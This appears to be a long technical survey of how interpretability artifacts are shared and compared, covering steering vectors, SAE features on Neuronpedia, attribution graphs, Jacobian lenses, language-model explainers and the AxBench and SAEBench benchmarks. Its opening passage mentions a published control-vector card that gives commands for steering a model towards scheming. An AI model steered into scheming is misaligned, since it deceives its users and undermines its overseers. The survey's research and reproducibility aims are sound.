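Hugging Face accepts control vectors with no documentation. For example, schnapper79's *control_vectors* contains a GGUF file with 1.71 million numbers but no model card. It is in a collection called Lumikabra, a clue to which model it is for, but the page doesn't give the contrasting prompts or a recommended strength.

The card for *GLM 4.6 control vectors* gives complete commands. To steer towards scheming, for example, users load two files together, one that removes a bias and one that adds the trait, each at a strength of 1.0. The command for creative writing also turns off the model's reasoning through a chat template setting. According to the card, very simple prompts like "Hi" may get irrelevant replies if reasoning is on and the model is heavily compressed. The published record should therefore include the model's compression too, even though it doesn't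 change the vector file.

trollkotze, in *miqu-control-vectors*, included a script for extracting the vectors, a file of emotion prompts, and patches for llama.cpp and *repeng*. The script and prompts make it possible to recompute the vectors. The patches are useful only with the versions of the software that they modify, so the release also needs to identify those versions.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to the Eiffel Tower

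For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic hosted a version of Claude Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because its researchers had clamped an SAE feature for the bridge at a high value. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the demonstration, because the model's weights are private and Anthropic has disclosed only that the feature was in a middle layer. Louapre tried the same idea on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a public SAE, which had one clear Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, number 21576.

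Anthropic reported using strengths of five to ten times a feature's highest activation. For the Eiffel Tower feature, that would be about 24 to 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Below 5, the vector had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often but became less fluent, and at higher strengths it repeated the letter E. The best value was 8.5, or 1.8 times the highest activation. Louapre could not explain why Anthropic's much higher values worked. A feature's highest activation depends partly on how the SAE scales its inputs, so multiples of it may not be comparable between SAEs.

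In the main evaluation, a language model gave each reply to 400 new prompts three scores from 0 to 2, for referring to the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and fluency. The steered model averaged 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, respectively. Louapre combined each reply's three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The steered model averaged 0.44 on this measure, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed in its system prompt to always mention the tower.

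Clamping increased references to the tower without reducing the other scores. This agrees with Anthropic's choice to clamp but contradicts AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, which found clamping less effective than adding in Gemma models. Louapre next lowered the temperature to 0.5 and added a penalty for repeated tokens, and the replies became more fluent. Because Louapre changed both settings at once, the experiment doesn't show which one helped. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at four layers was only slightly better than steering one.

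Anthropic's basic method worked on a much smaller model, but its rule for choosing the steering strength did not, so someone who had only the rule and the feature would have got gibberish.

### Emotion vectors in another model

Anthropic studied emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they influence what the model writes. The developer of traitinterp, an open-source tool for computing and testing such vectors, repeated part of that study on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Claude's vectors would not work in Llama even if Anthropic released them, so the developer had to compute new ones.

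The developer judged the results mostly similar, with one exception. At the position where the assistant's reply begins, Llama's emotion readings correlated with the user's emotion at r = 0.63, compared with 0.11 in Claude. A reading that appears to measure the assistant's anger in Llama may therefore partly measure the user's. A vector's label can be misleading in a new model even when the method for computing the vector has carried over.

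traitinterp chooses a layer automatically. If steering results are available, it picks the vector that strengthens the trait most while keeping the text coherent. Otherwise, it uses the vector that best separates examples of a new kind, or failing that, held-out examples from the original dataset.

To steer the model, the tool searches layers between 30% and 60% of the model's depth, roughly layers 10 to 19 in a 32-layer model. At each layer, it starts with the steering vector scaled to the length of a typical activation. GPT-4.1 mini then scores replies to five questions for the trait and for coherence, each out of 100. The tool multiplies the vector's strength by about 1.3 if coherence is above 77 and by about 0.85 otherwise, and repeats this for five steps.

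A different judge, coherence limit or set of questions could lead to a different layer, so a release should include all three as well as the chosen layer. The search also deliberately stops close to the point where the text breaks down, so the same amount of steering could produce incoherent text on a prompt that tolerates less of it than the five questions do.

By default, traitinterp records many settings only in the names of its folders. The path to a vector identifies the trait, token positions, component, method and layer. For the model, the path has only a label such as `instruct`, which a separate `config.json` links to the model's name, for example Qwen3.5-9B. Copying only `layer15.pt` to Hugging Face therefore loses all of these settings except the layer number.

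### Murano's California feature

Anthropic's work also inspired Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiment with California, but they do not call it a reproduction. They added a normalized vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B Instruct, whereas Anthropic clamped a feature in Claude.

To find the feature, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran six sentences containing "California" through a Gemma Scope SAE and ranked eight candidates by their average activation on that word. They took the first candidate whose direction most strongly promoted three variants of "California" as the next token. As they point out, this method doesn't show that the feature responds only to California.

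All four test replies collapsed into repetition at a strength of 2,000, and some were breaking down at 420. Replies at 150, the only other strength tested, didn't show coherent control of the topic either. The paper doesn't give the typical length of an activation at layer 20, so readers can't express these strengths as percentages of that length or compare them with Louapre's 8.5.

The tested values are also far apart. Louapre's useful range ran from 5 to 10, a factor of two, whereas the steps from 150 to 420 and from 420 to 2,000 are factors of 2.8 and nearly five. If Gemma's useful range is as narrow as Llama's, the experiment could have missed it.

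### How much do effects vary between prompts?

An average score can hide large differences between replies. In Louapre's evaluation, a reply with no zeros on the three criteria has a harmonic mean of at least 1. The steered model averaged 0.44, so at least 56% of its replies must have scored zero on at least one criterion. Louapre elsewhere says that about 20% of prompts had a zero, which must refer to one of the improved versions. Louapre had not yet looked for a pattern in these failures.

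The best strength also depends on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the steered Llama described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11.

Positive and negative strengths can have different limits. In an example from Vogel, a vector for psychedelic intoxication turned a pitch for a television show into a string of repeated letters at a strength of 2.2, but the pitch was sober and readable at −2.2. The example covers only one prompt, but it is a reason to test both signs.

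Two studies from 2026 also found uneven effects. Steering worked in only a small share of Jedryszek and Crook's samples, and the best place to apply DreamReader's spectacles intervention depended on the prompt. The studies' models and measures differ too much to combine the results into a general failure rate.

So much variation means that small tests are unreliable. Louapre estimates the smallest difference between two averages that would count as statistically significant as

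2 × 1.96 / √N

standard deviations, where N is the total number of replies in both groups. With 400 replies per group, the result is 0.14. With the 50 prompts that Louapre used for each strength, it is 0.39, so the sweep could not reliably separate neighbouring strengths. With five questions per group, as in traitinterp's search, it is 1.24. Using the same questions in both groups makes the comparison more sensitive, but five questions still cover very few kinds of prompt.

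### Which test results to publish

A release should include scores for a range of strengths, with the result for each prompt. Users can then see how wide the useful range is and which kinds of prompt it doesn't work for. The developers should choose the strength using one set of prompts and report results on another. Louapre did this by splitting about 800 instructions in half.

The results also need baselines. The unsteered model shows how often the behaviour appears anyway, and a plain instruction in the prompt shows whether steering works better than prompting. A random vector of the same length is useful too, because adding any large enough vector will change a model's replies.

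Scores from a language model judge should be published with the judge's name, version and instructions. Louapre found the judge rather literal: it sometimes did not count a large metal structure in Paris as a reference to the Eiffel Tower. Simple automatic measures are a useful supplement, though their quality varies. The share of repeated three-word sequences correlated strongly with fluency (r = −0.9), while the presence of the word "Eiffel" correlated only moderately with the judge's score for references to the tower (r = 0.45).

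Finally, developers can include a short test that shows whether the vector is working at all. It needs the token IDs of one prompt, the activation at the hook point before and after steering, and the model's reply with greedy decoding. With an affected version of llama.cpp, the steered reply would have matched the unsteered one, and the user would have known to check the software before doubting the vector.

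## Where are features and steering directions shared, and do they last?

Readers can check a paper's claim about an SAE feature much more easily if a web page shows what activates that feature. Neuronpedia provides such pages for tens of millions of features, along with tools for testing and steering them. The weights behind many of these pages are on the Hugging Face Hub. But a page can change after a paper cites it, and Neuronpedia, a free service, could close.

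### From neurons to SAE features and back

Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data from OpenAI and an earlier collection by Neel Nanda. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how it became a game in which players explained neurons and a language model scored their explanations. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. With Joseph Bloom's guidance, he turned the site into a host for SAEs, with steering and an API.

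In March 2025, Lin published the site's code and more than 4 TB of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and concepts, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations.

According to Neuronpedia, the collection had passed 5 TB by November 2026. Its home page offers a search across 50 million features, but Gemma Scope 2 alone has more than 64 million, so some of the site's figures are probably out of date.

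Neuronpedia's newest large addition, announced in November 2026, is a collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million community explanations. The *Introduction* in Neuronpedia's documentation gives the same number of neurons but ten models. The new collection is more than 230 times as large as the one the site started with, which covered the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. The community explanations cover at most 15% of the new neurons.

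Neurons are harder to interpret than SAE features but easier to cite. A neuron's number comes from the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on which SAE a researcher used or on the random seed used to train that SAE.

### One feature's page

Each feature's web address consists of the site's name followed by the model, the SAE and the feature number, for example:

```
gemma-3-27b-it/16-gemmascope-2-res-262k/141630
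```

Feature 141630 of a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B's chat version is labeled "the concept of drift". According to the feature's page on Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the label using a method called `np_acts-logits-general`. The page also gives the path to the SAE in Google's repository, but not the revision.

Below the label, a dashboard shows the passages that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The passages come from 238,145 chat excerpts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens in total. A feature for something rare in conversations, such as the Supreme Court citations that Paulo and Belrose found, may have few good examples in this text, even if it responds to them reliably.

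A language model writes a label by reading the top examples and describing what they have in common. Users can vote on labels or add their own, and another language model scores some labels out of 100, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*.

Visitors can also type their own text and see how strongly the feature activates on each token. For the drift feature, they could try sentences about continental drift, a drifting boat and a conversation that drifts off topic. If only one of these activated the feature, the label would be too broad. For steering, visitors choose the strength, temperature and seed.

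Programs can get the same data in JSON by adding `/api/feature/` after the site's name in the address. The site limits how often each user can do this, but researchers can request a higher limit for free. For a whole SAE, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) asks users to download the public bulk exports instead of "hammering" the API. Fetching this SAE's features one at a time would take about 262,000 requests, while the whole site received 100,000 on a record day in 2025.

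### How to contribute an SAE or a vector

To add an SAE to Neuronpedia, a researcher first fills out a short form. In *Upload Your SAEs*, Neuronpedia promises a reply within 72 hours and describes the rest of the process as "somewhat manual". Someone has to run the model over a large amount of text, save the strongest activations for every feature, and have a language model write the labels. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source package, can produce the dashboards for any SAE in SAELens, so an SAE that already loads in SAELens is easier to add.

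Researchers can also do this work on their own copy of Neuronpedia and export the results. Neuronpedia then adds the export to a public collection, and anyone else running a copy of the site can import it. Lin described this as work in progress when he announced it in 2025.

Users can steer with their own vectors on the site, and some published vectors have their own pages. For the Assistant Axis, Chanin and colleagues link to the vector's dashboard, the capping demo, the paper and the code.

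### What the Hugging Face Hub stores, and what it doesn't check

Each project on the Hub has its own repository, which keeps a history of changes and gives every version a commit hash. A user can request one exact version by passing the hash as the `revision`. For the SAE behind the drift feature, the command to download the settings would be

```
hf_hub_download(
  repo_id="google/gemma-scope-2-27b-it",
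  filename="resid_post/layer_16_width_262k_l0_medium/config.json",
  revision="<commit hash>",
)
```

If the user leaves out the last argument, the command downloads the latest version. A pinned revision protects against later changes to the files, but not against the owner deleting the repository or making it private.

The owner describes the files in a model card, which combines free text with a few machine-readable fields. SAELens tags its uploads `saelens`, so researchers can find them with one search. The tag identifies the library that wrote the files and doesn't indicate their quality. SAELens also writes a basic card, so the uploads by seonglae and chanind have the same title.

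Hugging Face's security scans don't run an SAE on the model named in its card or check that the hook point is right, so a complete repository that is safe to load can still contain errors. The Hub also doesn't record which papers used which files. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduced a public index that groups tools, papers and replications by topic, but it depends on volunteers to add entries.

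Neuronpedia keeps some of its files on the Hub. In spring 2026, it had 35 model repositories there, including many SAEs for GPT-2 small that it had not updated since 2024.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model computed its next token. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for making these graphs. The library uses transcoders, like those in Gemma Scope 2, to break each MLP's computation into features.

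Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", circuit-tracer takes the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or 95% of the total probability, whichever comes first. It then works backwards to calculate how much each feature and each input token contributed directly to those predictions and to other features. Error nodes represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders fail to reconstruct.

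The library keeps the attention patterns fixed during this calculation, so the contributions are exact, but the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular token. In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a type of graph from OpenMOSS that includes features for attention, initially for one small Qwen model.

Anthropic (2025) released the tools on May 29. About two weeks later, Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that users had already made almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software, provided that they use the same JSON format. Shortened, a file looks like this:

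```
{
  "metadata": {
    "slug": "michael-jordan",
    "scan": "gemma-2-2b",
    "prompt": "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of",
    "prompt_tokens": [...]
  },
  "qParams": {},
  "nodes": [...],
  "links": [{"source": "E_2_0", "target": "0_253_1", "weight": 12.96}]
}
```

The `slug` is the graph's name, and `scan` identifies the model. The link in the example runs from an input token to feature 253 in layer 0. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* includes a form that checks a file against the format and lists any errors.

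A file can pass this check and still lack information needed to recreate the graph. The fields for the transcoders' addresses, the version of the generating software and the settings are all optional, and even a link without a weight is valid. Neuronpedia offers two sets of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, and the `scan` field is `gemma-2-2b` for both, so a valid file might not show which set produced the graph.

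Feature numbers can go wrong without causing an error. If a graph uses Neuronpedia's dashboards, each node has to combine the layer l and the feature index i into one number:

(l + i)(l + i + 1) / 2 + i

Feature 253 in layer 0 is encoded as 253 × 254 / 2 + 253 = 32,384. A researcher who writes 253 instead has written the code for feature 0 in layer 22, since 22 × 23 / 2 + 0 = 253. The validator would accept either number, and because Gemma 2 2B has a layer 22, the site could show a real but unrelated feature.

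The amount of pruning also affects what a reader sees. Full graphs are too dense to read, so circuit-tracer keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for a chosen share of total influence. If four nodes have shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a threshold of 0.8 keeps two of them and a threshold of 0.95 keeps three. Two researchers could therefore publish different graphs from the same calculation. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the library's package page, shows how to save a graph before pruning. Publishing that file as well lets readers choose their own threshold.

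The shared format has already been useful outside Neuronpedia. Michael J. Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, built a tool that loads any compatible graph and uses a method from systems biology to search it for small patterns of connections (Lin and colleagues describe the tool in the same April post). But a graph is only a hypothesis about the model, as Neuronpedia notes, and researchers still have to test it by changing features and measuring the effect.

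### Jacobian lenses

Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026 to read which words a model represents internally before it writes them. Neuronpedia gives the example of asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens's top entry is "spiders".

A lens contains one matrix for each layer. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lens files from an open replication, gives the formulas

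J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

Here h_l is the activation after layer l, and h_final is the last residual stream vector at the same or a later token. The matrix J_l estimates how a small change in h_l affects h_final, averaged over tokens and prompts. W_U converts the result into logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

Fitting a lens takes many passes through the model (*jspace-lenses* used 1,000 prompts), so sharing the result saves a lot of computing. By July 2026, Neuronpedia provided fitted lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lens's 32 matrices contain about 537 million numbers, or roughly 1.1 GB at two bytes each. The values depend on the prompts and random estimates used in fitting, so two lenses for the same model may differ.

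Published lenses can also serve as a reference for people who write their own code. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which contains lens data for many stages of one model's training, describes four wrong attempts that all gave plausible numbers. The developer found the errors only by comparing the results with a published lens. One convention to get right was that "layer l" meant the residual stream leaving that layer, a familiar source of mistakes in locating hook points.

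*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. This is useful evidence for one fairly large model, but Anthropic's claims about what the lens shows still need to be tested on small or older models, even if a lens file is available for them.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer translates an activation into English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text. If the reconstruction is close, the text must carry information about the activation, but individual statements in it can still be false. Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate and ask for tests that developers can't easily game.

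Neuronpedia hosts Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each user can make 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so explaining every token of a 2,000-token conversation takes just over an hour. Neuronpedia has also published 8-bit versions of both verbalizers on the Hub, probably the ones the site runs. Researchers who load the original, more precise weights may get slightly different text from the site's. The two 8-bit files had 12 and 17 downloads after about a month, which suggests most users prefer the website.

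Andy Xu trained an NLA for a much smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's team found it "surprisingly workable" for simple concepts but couldn't replicate more complex results such as poetry planning, in which a model chooses a rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it (Neuronpedia). The small model may not plan its rhymes, or it may plan them in a way that this NLA doesn't express. The team gave no prompts or success rates, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The report is still useful, because users of the file know not to conclude that the model has no plan when the NLA doesn't mention a rhyme.

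### Goodfire's closed interface

In September 2024, Goodfire launched a demonstration that let anyone chat with Llama 3 8B and turn its SAE features up or down. Goodfire has since deprecated the demonstration's interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers can no longer rely on code that calls the API, even if they recorded every setting.

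The notice doesn't cover the SAE weights that Goodfire released in January 2025. Neuronpedia added the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, with steering and an API (Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*), and still listed it a year later. Because Goodfire had published the weights, another organization could provide a service that Goodfire no longer offers.

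However, the January 2025 release did not include the SAE for Llama 3 8B used in the original demonstration. Goodfire also set steering strengths relative to the highest activation it had seen for each feature in its labelling data, so a researcher who recorded a slider position would need that maximum to convert it into a strength for other software. The labels may differ too, since Goodfire used Claude to write them.

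### Labels that change

Services can also change while they stay open. In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a labelling method that takes into account the tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that follow its strongest activations. In Lin's examples for Gemma 2 2B, one feature's label changed from a description of locations, political words and code to "cities". Another label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token after the feature's strongest activation was always the number 8.

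Both new labels are probably improvements, but they make it harder to repeat a study that chose its features by searching the labels. A search for citations would have found the second feature in May but might have missed it in July. In November 2025, Neuronpedia rewrote many labels for 26 Gemma Scope SAEs, which together contain about 1.6 million features.

Labels also depend on the instructions given to the language model. For an OpenAI model trained only on Python, the existing methods produced labels like "snippets of code", which fit almost every feature. Lin and colleagues report that a method written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Lin and Chanin also got reasonable labels for some features by giving the features' directions directly to an NLA's verbalizer, though they don't know why this works and tell readers to be sceptical.

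Readers sometimes can't tell from a feature's page which label is right. One feature on Neuronpedia has two labels, "Technical articles" and a sentence about mentions of large language models. The page lists no examples that activate the feature, and the tokens it promotes have no obvious connection to either label.

A paper should therefore identify a feature by its address and the SAE's revision, and treat the label as a dated comment. If labels influenced the choice of features, the paper should also include their exact text, the method and model that wrote them, and a copy of the examples. Papers should take similar care with graphs. Since November 2025, users have been able to download a Neuronpedia graph with its labels, so later rewrites don't affect their copy.

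### How to keep a usable copy

Neuronpedia protects its data better than most sites do because it offers bulk exports, which let anyone download the dashboards and labels while they are still online. Few researchers need all 5 TB of data. For a paper about 20 features, saving the JSON for each one takes a few minutes.

Neuronpedia's open code also lets other people run the site themselves, publicly or privately, with their own models and data. Lin wrote in 2025 that the biggest risk was that the code would be too poorly documented or structured for others to use. New copies can connect to Neuronpedia's public database and model servers, which makes them easy to set up, but they would stop working if those servers shut down. An independent copy needs its own database and enough GPUs to run the models.

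Even an independent copy of the site may not reproduce the original's live results. Neuronpedia moved its production work to interp-engine in 2026, so a test from 2025 ran on different software. Researchers should save the activations they report, because a link to a live test only lets readers rerun it on the site's current software.

Web addresses are also unreliable as permanent references. Neuronpedia's suggested citation gives the year 2023 and the home page, with no version or access date, although most of the content is newer. A DOI is a registered identifier that keeps pointing to an item if its web address changes. Zenodo, CERN's archive for research files, assigns one to each version of an upload, and Hugging Face can create one for a repository. A DOI doesn't preserve the file, so it matters who stores it. There is little reason not to archive a 16 kB steering vector as well as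 sharing it on Hugging Face. Archiving is still practical for the SAE behind the drift feature, which would take up about 11 GB at four bytes per number.

Much of this infrastructure depends on the same few people. Neuronpedia and SAELens both belong to Decode Research, so if it ran out of money, the website and the library that loads many of its SAEs could lose their maintainers at the same time. David Chanin leads development of SAELens and also trained the SAEs in five of the releases on Neuronpedia's home page. Michael Hanna maintains circuit-tracer. By mid-2025, Lin was apologizing for a backlog of unreviewed code contributions. A year later, SAELens had gained several new contributors, which makes it less dependent on one person.

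Neuronpedia's money comes mainly from grants. In November 2026, it named Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Having several funders reduces the risk that one funder's decision closes the site, but most of them support AI safety work and could change priorities together. Anthropic also developed several of the methods the site presents, including the Jacobian lens and NLAs. Users pay nothing, so heavy use increases Neuronpedia's costs without bringing in income.

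## Do shared artifacts make results comparable?

Two teams that load the same SAE from the Hugging Face Hub can still get results that are not comparable. If one reports that steering with the SAE's features works and the other that it fails, they may have picked different features, tuned the steering strength more or less carefully, or scored the replies differently. Sharing the SAE removes one source of disagreement, but a shared benchmark removes more because it also fixes the tasks, the data and the scoring.

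### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For their results to be comparable, two teams need to use the same model, layer and concepts. The concepts matter because "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than "closing brackets in computer code". Comparisons between SAEs should also hold sparsity fixed, because reconstruction quality depends on it. If a language model scores the replies, both teams need the same judge with the same instructions.

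The tuning budget is easier to overlook. Suppose that 20 steering strengths all work equally well, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 0.19 better than it is, and the best of five about 0.12 better. A team that tries more strengths therefore gets a higher score by luck, unless it retests the winning strength on new prompts.

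A new SAE design also needs a comparison with an SAE that has learned very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs built on random features matched fully trained ones on several standard tests. They recommend training three baselines alongside every new design, using the same data and settings but keeping the encoder or decoder at or near its starting values. If a baseline scores as well as the new design, the score is not evidence that training found meaningful features.

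### AxBench: simple methods against SAEs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., January 2025) introduced a benchmark for steering and for detecting whether a text contains a concept. Its concepts come from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each one has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it. The paper compares these features with prompting, difference of means, LoRA (which finetunes a model by training small additions to its weights) and several other methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

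In the steering test, the model answers general requests while each method pushes it towards a concept. The scoring is the same as in Louapre's later evaluation: a language model judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for fluency (f), following the instruction (i) and including the concept (c), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/f + 1/i + 1/c)

In one example from a later study, a model steered with a China feature was asked to suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, but described Beijing. The response got 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0. Another model, steered with an alcohol feature, correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. Its response got 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

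Prompting did best in *AxBench*, with an average of 0.894 across the two models. LoRA averaged 0.615, difference of means 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. SAEs were also not competitive at detecting concepts, where difference of means was among the best methods. These results were awkward for SAEs because an SAE can take weeks to train, while a difference of means takes minutes to compute. But a feature also scores badly if its label is wrong, and Wu and colleagues raised label quality as a caveat.

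### What the reply changed

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that AxBench had not done SAEs justice. They kept its instructions and scoring formula but changed much of the rest:

| | *AxBench* | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Neuronpedia's labels | Tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange |
| Choice of features | The feature with that label | The features that best match a tag |
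| SAEs | Those with labels on Neuronpedia | Sparser ones, with about 10 active features per token |
| Intervention | Adding the direction | Clamping the feature |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

The new labels come from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For every post, the researchers calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had a certain tag, and compared the predictions with the real tags. The usual measure of agreement is

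F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts correct predictions of the tag, FP counts predictions on posts without it, and FN counts tagged posts that the feature missed. This score depends on how common a tag is. To correct for that, Jørgensen and Hansen multiplied FP by a factor that treats every tag as if it appeared on one post in a thousand. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false positive then counts about ten times, which favours features that rarely activate on other topics.

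They dropped both tags with few posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They tested each match at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, for 400 replies per match, and used cross-validation so that no strength was scored on the same replies used to choose it.

With these changes, SAE steering came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA and matched it on several forums, but it still scored below prompting. The improvement also appeared at layer 17, which the researchers had not used when developing their method, so it did not come simply from tuning the method to one layer.

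### Which differences would a configuration have shown?

Most rows of the table are settings, and a text-comparison tool would have listed them in seconds if both teams had published resolved configurations. Those configurations might also have prevented a misunderstanding. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single strength for all features, and present their own choice of a strength for each feature as an improvement. But *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. A line such as `strength: best of the candidates, per concept` would have made that clear.

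The reply also leaves two details unclear. Its methods section names GPT-4o as the judge, but its discussion compares human ratings with those from GPT-4o-mini. Its experiments steer the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but it doesn't state whether the SAEs were trained on the chat or the base version.

Shared artifacts did help narrow down the cause. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their official Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. So their version of the test was probably sound, and the improvement came from the features and labels. Varying sparsity made little difference. The features their method had selected still steered better than random ones when given back their original Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain comes from selecting better features rather than labeling them better.

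The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own concepts and nobody has run LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because tags are simpler. LoRA might well improve too, and then the SAEs would again score lower than LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen partly answer this objection. On the concept rating alone, their features scored nearly as high as prompting, whereas randomly chosen features had scored far lower, so easier labels can't explain the whole improvement. This is good evidence that the selected features cause what their labels describe, but it doesn't show how they compare with LoRA.

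### A disagreement about the right test

Even with identical configurations, the two teams would disagree about what steering scores are for. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular topic can't choose from only the 50 topics that work best. For that user, AxBench's test is closer to the real task, and prompting beats steering in both studies. Jørgensen and Hansen regard prompting as a somewhat unfair comparison, since the model's developers trained it to follow instructions, and they describe steering as "*controlled* damage" with little use in production. They value steering as a way to check feature labels. If activating a feature makes the model write about dinosaurs, the dinosaur label is more than a coincidence in one dataset. It is reasonable to test only the best matches for this purpose.

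The model judge is a source of error in both tests. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave some replies 0 for a concept they plainly contained. For example, a feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and one labelled "cavalry" turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the replies more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method. The researchers published every reply in a table, so others can rescore them with a different judge without running the model.

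Other tasks can also reverse the ranking. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered with one SAE feature associated with reasoning and reduced the strength with each token, because constant steering often made the model repeat a single word. This method beat difference of means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on a test of following instructions. Louapre also found SAE steering better than AxBench had suggested, but worse than a plain instruction. Prompting seems hard to beat for putting a topic into a reply. Whether SAEs or difference of means works better depends on the task and on how researchers choose the features.

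### SAEBench and its metrics

AxBench tests what people can do with a feature, while Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to measure the quality of whole SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs with different designs, using adapted versions of existing training algorithms, and published the results in an interactive browser on Neuronpedia. The core metrics cover reconstruction and sparsity. Others test how well a few features can classify text, how well a language model can describe features, and whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others. Further tests cover removing knowledge from a model and particular faults in SAEs.

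Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the general quality metrics. He is a co-author of SAEBench, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad. He first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with different seeds. Because the SAE never changed, any difference in score was noise in the test. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs have to differ by about

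2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The results varied enormously:

| Metric | What it measures | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | Accuracy of a classifier that uses five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | The same, on 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | Whether a label predicts when a feature activates | 0.839 | 0.016 |
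| RAVEL, disentanglement | Changing one attribute of an entity but not others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 features | Removing a bias from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 features | Damaging one classifier but not related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For SCR, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are men. They switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For TPP, they train one classifier per profession, switch off the features that matter most to one classifier, and check whether the others still work. With 50 features, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is nearly as large as the score.

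A test with low noise can still be consistently wrong, so Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs and tested them at 28 points during training. With 500 features switched off, both SCR and TPP declined as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

Chanin also checked whether the metrics agree. Across the four SAEs, which he had deliberately made very different, the rankings by different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44. He then compared four variants of one design, each trained with three seeds, and the average correlation fell to 0.08. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from noise, and four of the seven were simple measures of reconstruction. On several other metrics, the best variant was different for each seed. Most papers that propose a new SAE make small comparisons of this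 kind, so a claimed improvement on one metric with one seed is weak evidence. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the rest.

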